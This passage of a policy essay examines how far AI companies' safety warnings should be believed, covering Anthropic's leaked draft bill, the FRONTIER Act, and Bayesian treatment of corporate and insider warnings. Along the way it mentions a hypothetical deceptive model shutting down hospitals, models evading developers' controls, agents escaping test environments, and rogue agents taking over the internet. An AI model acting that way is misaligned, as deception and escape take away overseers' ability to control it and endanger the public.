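- The government can block a model that fails, but only because of those four risks and with protections against political favoritism.
- The testers are either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.
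- Developers protect their models against theft and work with the government against major attackers.
- Developers promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

Quartz reports that the threshold is 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's.

This is the option-value argument again, with a date on which the waiting ends. The position is reasonable, but the history only partly fits it. Most of the evidence that changed minds in 2026 came from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, both published voluntarily rather than under a disclosure law. The proposal also looks much like SB 1047, a bill Amodei says he had mixed feelings about. Most of that bill's duties would have begun in January 2025. Amodei worries that the government's early steps are at least a year behind the technology.

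Two days after Anthropic asked Congress to create a power to block AI models, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of the company's models. This probably influenced what Anthropic asked for next.

### The bill that leaked in October

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson said the draft represented the company's June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Safety groups thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill then before Congress.

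| Question | FRONTIER Act (July version) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model? | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Who checks the developer? | Auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but need no license |
| What happens to state laws like SB 53? | The bill overrides them | The draft overrides them, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

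The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

Hashim (2026) collects the main criticisms in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department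 could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress.

Going to court also slows the response. In the earlier example of a deceptive model that shuts down hospitals on day 10, officials who received a report on day 3 were ready to act on day 7. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would then have three days to read the evidence and rule before the shutdown. Courts can issue temporary orders that quickly, but a judge who must weigh every technical question afresh might need longer.

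Hashim concedes that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its rules on security and automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act was also a flawed benchmark. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the act's forerunner the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

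Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered critics of the draft bill in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He promised new wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. The blocking power needed protection against abuse, he said, but the bar for using it "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the damage thresholds came from California law, but that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He also said the draft left export controls and other national security powers in place. That is an advantage over the July FRONTIER Act, which would have made orders under the act the only way for federal officials to restrict a model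 over an imminent catastrophic risk.

Mowshowitz was not satisfied, arguing that an emergency power over AI has to stop the model first and leave the dispute for later, because some AI failures cannot be undone. He also took the draft as a sign that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone.

In November Amodei moved closer to the critics' position on state laws. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also added speed limits on AI research to the list of what a law should contain.

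A company can be right about a danger and still propose a remedy that serves its own interests. The draft is weak evidence either way on whether AI is dangerous, but it is a good reason for Congress to write the rules itself and treat a company's text as one submission among many.

### What OpenAI and Nvidia have asked for

OpenAI's requests have changed with the political climate. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. In March 2025 the company asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, and in May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for binding rules on the pace of development.

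A company's position on an actual bill is more informative than a general call for regulation. In September 2026, Massachusetts was considering whether to require developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic supported the requirement, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

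Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, is more skeptical. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in December 2025 that separate state rules would bring the industry to a halt and that one federal standard would be wiser. He is also one of several technology executives who have criticized Amodei, directly or indirectly, for being too gloomy about AI, exaggerating the dangers of open-source models or having too much power, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的"抽象"B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, since it sells more chips if development goes faster, and it would have a reason to reassure the public whether or not the danger was real.

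### The dispute over self-interest

Many people suspect that AI companies issue warnings as advertising. Mike Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, wrote that the Mythos announcement was either superb marketing hype or proper caution, and guessed that the truth lay in between. Quartz described an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 as partly "a positioning statement".

The suspicion is strongest for hacking, because the same skill makes a model both dangerous and worth buying. It is weaker for extinction, because that risk would hardly attract a customer such as a hospital that wants help with paperwork. According to The Information's profile, a director suggested in a meeting that the company run a campaign about AI's benefits, such as new medicines. Amodei refused immediately because he thought the subject was a matter of human survival. Anthropic later ran a World Cup television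 advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. In his June essay, Amodei rejects the idea that AI merely has a public relations problem and says people are worried because the risks are real.

Some people also suspect that these companies want rules that would hold back rivals. Testing and audits cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a small one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf thinks the industry needs regulation but does not want Amodei to set the terms.

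A law that slows AI development by limiting how fast each company's models may improve keeps the leading company ahead, but one that caps how capable any model may be lets the others catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may make the plan more practical, but it also means a company gives up little by supporting it. His promise to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, whatever other companies do, is a stronger signal because it requires his company to give up more.

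A third reason for doubt, which holds even if everyone is honest, is that people who worry about AI are more likely to apply to a company known for worrying about it. Amodei writes in his November essay that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He presents this as a way to push rivals to adopt it, which it may be, but it also means Anthropic's staff would be unusually worried even if the danger were small.

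There are also good reasons to listen to AI company employees. They see models and test results that outsiders don't. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei says Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. The public heard about them only on April 7, so people inside the company knew of the jump in hacking ability at least five weeks before everyone else. Some who spoke out also gave up money, as Coxon did when he left before his Anthropic shares vested.

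*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October argument between Amodei and Calvin about Anthropic's record. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had helped safety and hurt the business. The table lists four of them, plus a political donation, with another possible motive for each.

| Decision | What it cost | Another possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Mythos-class models off general sale until June | Sales, and by Amodei's account much of a lead of several months | The safeguards were not ready, and a harmful release would have damaged the company |
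| Strict blocks on biological questions | Customers, since rivals use the blocks as a selling point | Fear of lawsuits |
| Backing SB 53 | Political trouble when AI regulation was unpopular | Anthropic already did most of what the law required |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Revenue | Goodwill in Washington, and less help for competitors |
| Giving $20 million to a group that backs pro-safety candidates | $20 million | Influence over the rules |

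The $20 million donation, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), is small compared with Anthropic's sales. It equals about two and a half hours of revenue at the $70 billion a year that The Information's profile gives for August, though sales were lower in February, when the company made the pledge. A rival group that favors lighter regulation planned to spend $125 million.

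The delay of Mythos is the most convincing evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic lost months of sales while it had a short-lived lead. Anthropic said that by October a Chinese model called GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

Calvin's own list of nine included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the end of Anthropic's promise to pause on its own, and a letter to Congress, later retracted, in which Anthropic blamed a hacking incident on a misconfigured test rather than on the model's goals. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that the company had needed the flexibility it gained by changing its safety policy. He accepted that Anthropic should have handled the letter and the draft bill better.

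Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's nine decisions required sacrifices, but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The two lists are compatible, since Anthropic has made real sacrifices for safety and has also spent enormous sums on going faster, as one would expect of a company that believes AI is dangerous but still wants to be first.

### How much a warning should change someone's mind

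Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these reasons. It starts with the odds someone gave the danger before hearing the warning, and multiplies them by a ratio:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)*

A company's warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the company is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. If the company would have given the warning either way, the public learns almost nothing from it, however alarming it sounds.

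Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. One company warns readily. It would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 75% of the time if it were not, a ratio of 1.2. A second company dislikes bad publicity, so it would warn 40% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not, a ratio of 4.

| Company | Ratio | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
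|---|---|---|---|
| Warns easily | 1.2 | 12% | 4% |
| Seldom warns | 4 | 31% | 7% |

The first result can be checked by counting. In 1,000 such situations, the danger is real in 100, and the first company warns in 90 of them. It also warns in 675 of the 900 harmless ones. So 90 of its 765 warnings are right, or about 12%.

Less intuitively, the last column shows that silence from a company that usually warns is fairly reassuring. If Anthropic tested a new model and announced that it saw no serious risk, that should probably change a skeptic's view more than another warning would.

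If a rule is useful only when the danger is real, and the chance of that is 10%, the rule must prevent harm worth at least ten times its cost to be worthwhile. The weak warning lowers that multiple to 8.5 and the strong one to about 3.3. An inexpensive reporting rule may well meet the threshold without any warning, so the speaker's credibility matters most for expensive rules.

The numbers are invented, but the ratio is clearly higher when outsiders can test the warning, because a company that exaggerates will probably be caught. When Anthropic said Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute and Epoch AI could check, and they largely agreed. Nobody can check a prediction of extinction that way. The ratio is also higher when the warning comes from someone who used to dismiss the danger, such as Dean Ball, who changed his mind about SB 53.

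Cost raises the ratio too, but only by making dishonesty less likely. Someone who gives up shares to issue a warning almost certainly believes it, and may still be wrong. There is also the size of the company to consider. If a firm has 3,000 employees and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning even though the danger is not real, the chance that at least one does so is

*1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%*

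One dramatic resignation is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger if many people resign, or if the person who leaves describes facts that others can verify.

### Many warnings from one company

In September 2026, Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Amodei, who all worked or had recently worked at Anthropic, gave grave warnings. Suppose a lawmaker had put the chance of danger at 10%. If the warnings were independent, and each was four times as likely to be given if the danger was real as if it was not, the lawmaker could multiply the four ratios to get 256 and raise that estimate to 97%.

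The four warnings were not independent. The people who gave them had seen much of the same evidence, worked with the same colleagues, and joined a company that attracts worried people. If the company's internal tests are misleading, they probably misled all four. Suppose the first warning has a likelihood ratio of 4 and each later one has a ratio of only 1.2, because most of what it contains is already in the first. The combined ratio is 4 × 1.2³ ≈ 6.9, and the chance of danger is 43%. If the later warnings add nothing, the chance is 31%.

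Agreement from outside a company is stronger evidence than agreement within it. OpenAI's chief scientist, who also gave a warning that month, works for a rival with different models and data. But researchers at the two companies read the same papers and move between the same employers, so their views may not be fully independent. Published forecasts may also rely on some of the same evidence as the warnings, since the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier largely because of METR's study of Anthropic.

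Lawmakers should be equally skeptical of reassurance. If the heads of several companies that sell chips and open models all call the danger exaggerated, lawmakers should not count that as several independent opinions either.

### The record of earlier alarms

People who remember earlier AI scares have a reason to doubt new ones. But when no disaster follows an alarm, the danger may never have existed, it may have been real but further off, or people may have taken precautions that worked.

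In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but it probably did not prevent much either, since other researchers had built a comparable model by then. The alarm about GPT-2 itself was false, but OpenAI was early in warning about machines that write convincing text, since spam and fraud written by AI are now common.

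Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's safety team there worried that the model might reach artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks. According to The Information's profile, the worry delayed a $1 billion investment by Microsoft for months. GPT-3 came nowhere near that level.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence open letter that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei were among the signers of the May letter.

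The first letter did not predict a disaster within six months, so the absence of one does not refute it. It now looks early. It warned of a race to build systems that nobody could reliably control, and in 2026 agents from several companies broke out of their test environments. But calling for action early has drawbacks. Amodei writes in his September essay that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he adds that some of the least sensible voices were the loudest in 2023 and 2024, and that their demands for extreme action without evidence made a backlash inevitable. The second letter gave no date, so nobody can judge yet whether it was right.

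The year 2000 computer bug is the usual example of a danger that preparation averted. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Engineers had found and fixed faults, so the danger was real. But countries that had spent much less also had few serious failures, so some of the money was probably wasted.

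Mythos Preview may turn out to be a similar case. Defenders had about six months between its announcement and the arrival of a Chinese model with nearly the same skill, and the number of serious flaws that organizations recorded rose sharply in that time. If no wave of attacks comes, some people will call the warning hype. Comparing organizations that installed the repairs with ones that did not would settle the question.

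| Alarm | What happened | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full release after nearly nine months, with no strong evidence of misuse | False for that model, early for the technology |
| GPT-3, before training | The model was far from general intelligence | False |
| Letter calling for a pause, 2023 | Agents escaped their tests three years later | Early |
| Statement on extinction, 2023 | It gave no date | Too soon to say |
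| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Defenders repaired flaws before a similar model appeared | Possibly averted in part |

Five cases are too few to estimate how often AI alarms are right, and people forget the dangers that nobody warned about. But the record suggests that companies and researchers have tended to warn too soon. That is a reason to give less weight to warnings with short deadlines, such as Amodei's warning that rogue agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. It counts less against warnings that give no date. It is also a reason to start with measures that will still be useful if the danger comes years later than expected.

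### What the public believes

Most Americans seem to want AI regulation but not to trust the company leaders who ask for it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies and 91% wanted guardrails on AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 65% hold both views (74 + 91 − 100). These views are consistent, because people who distrust a company have more reason to want a government to check on it.

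It is unclear from the 91% figure which rules people want. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a label on AI-generated pictures to a ban on superintelligence, and a person who favors guardrails in general may oppose a particular one after learning its drawbacks. A legislator can reasonably take the figure as permission to act, but not as support for any specific bill.

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, and asked how worried they were. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe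 but no less concerned about present harms. In every case, people worried more about the present harms.

The experiments are good evidence that individuals can worry about two things at once. They tell us less about legislatures, because a committee that spends a month on superintelligence has one less month to consider software used in hiring. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, and several years of alarming news might have a different effect.

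Older research suggests that people notice when someone speaks against their own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966), participants read arguments attributed to a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded almost nobody that courts should have less power, but was very persuasive when he argued that they should have more. AI executives who ask for strict rules might benefit in the same way, but only if the audience believes the rules would hurt them. People who think their warnings are advertising or an attack on smaller rivals do not believe that.

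AI companies may soon face more legal risk when they warn about their technology. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites statements by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

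If courts accept executives' warnings about AI as evidence against them, an executive who still issues one will be easier to believe, because it could cost the company a great deal. But fewer executives will take the risk, since their lawyers will tell them to say nothing. The public would then get fewer warnings, though more credible ones, and would be worse off when the danger is sudden and the company is the first to know. A law requiring companies to report dangers would limit the damage, since a company could no longer protect itself by keeping quiet.
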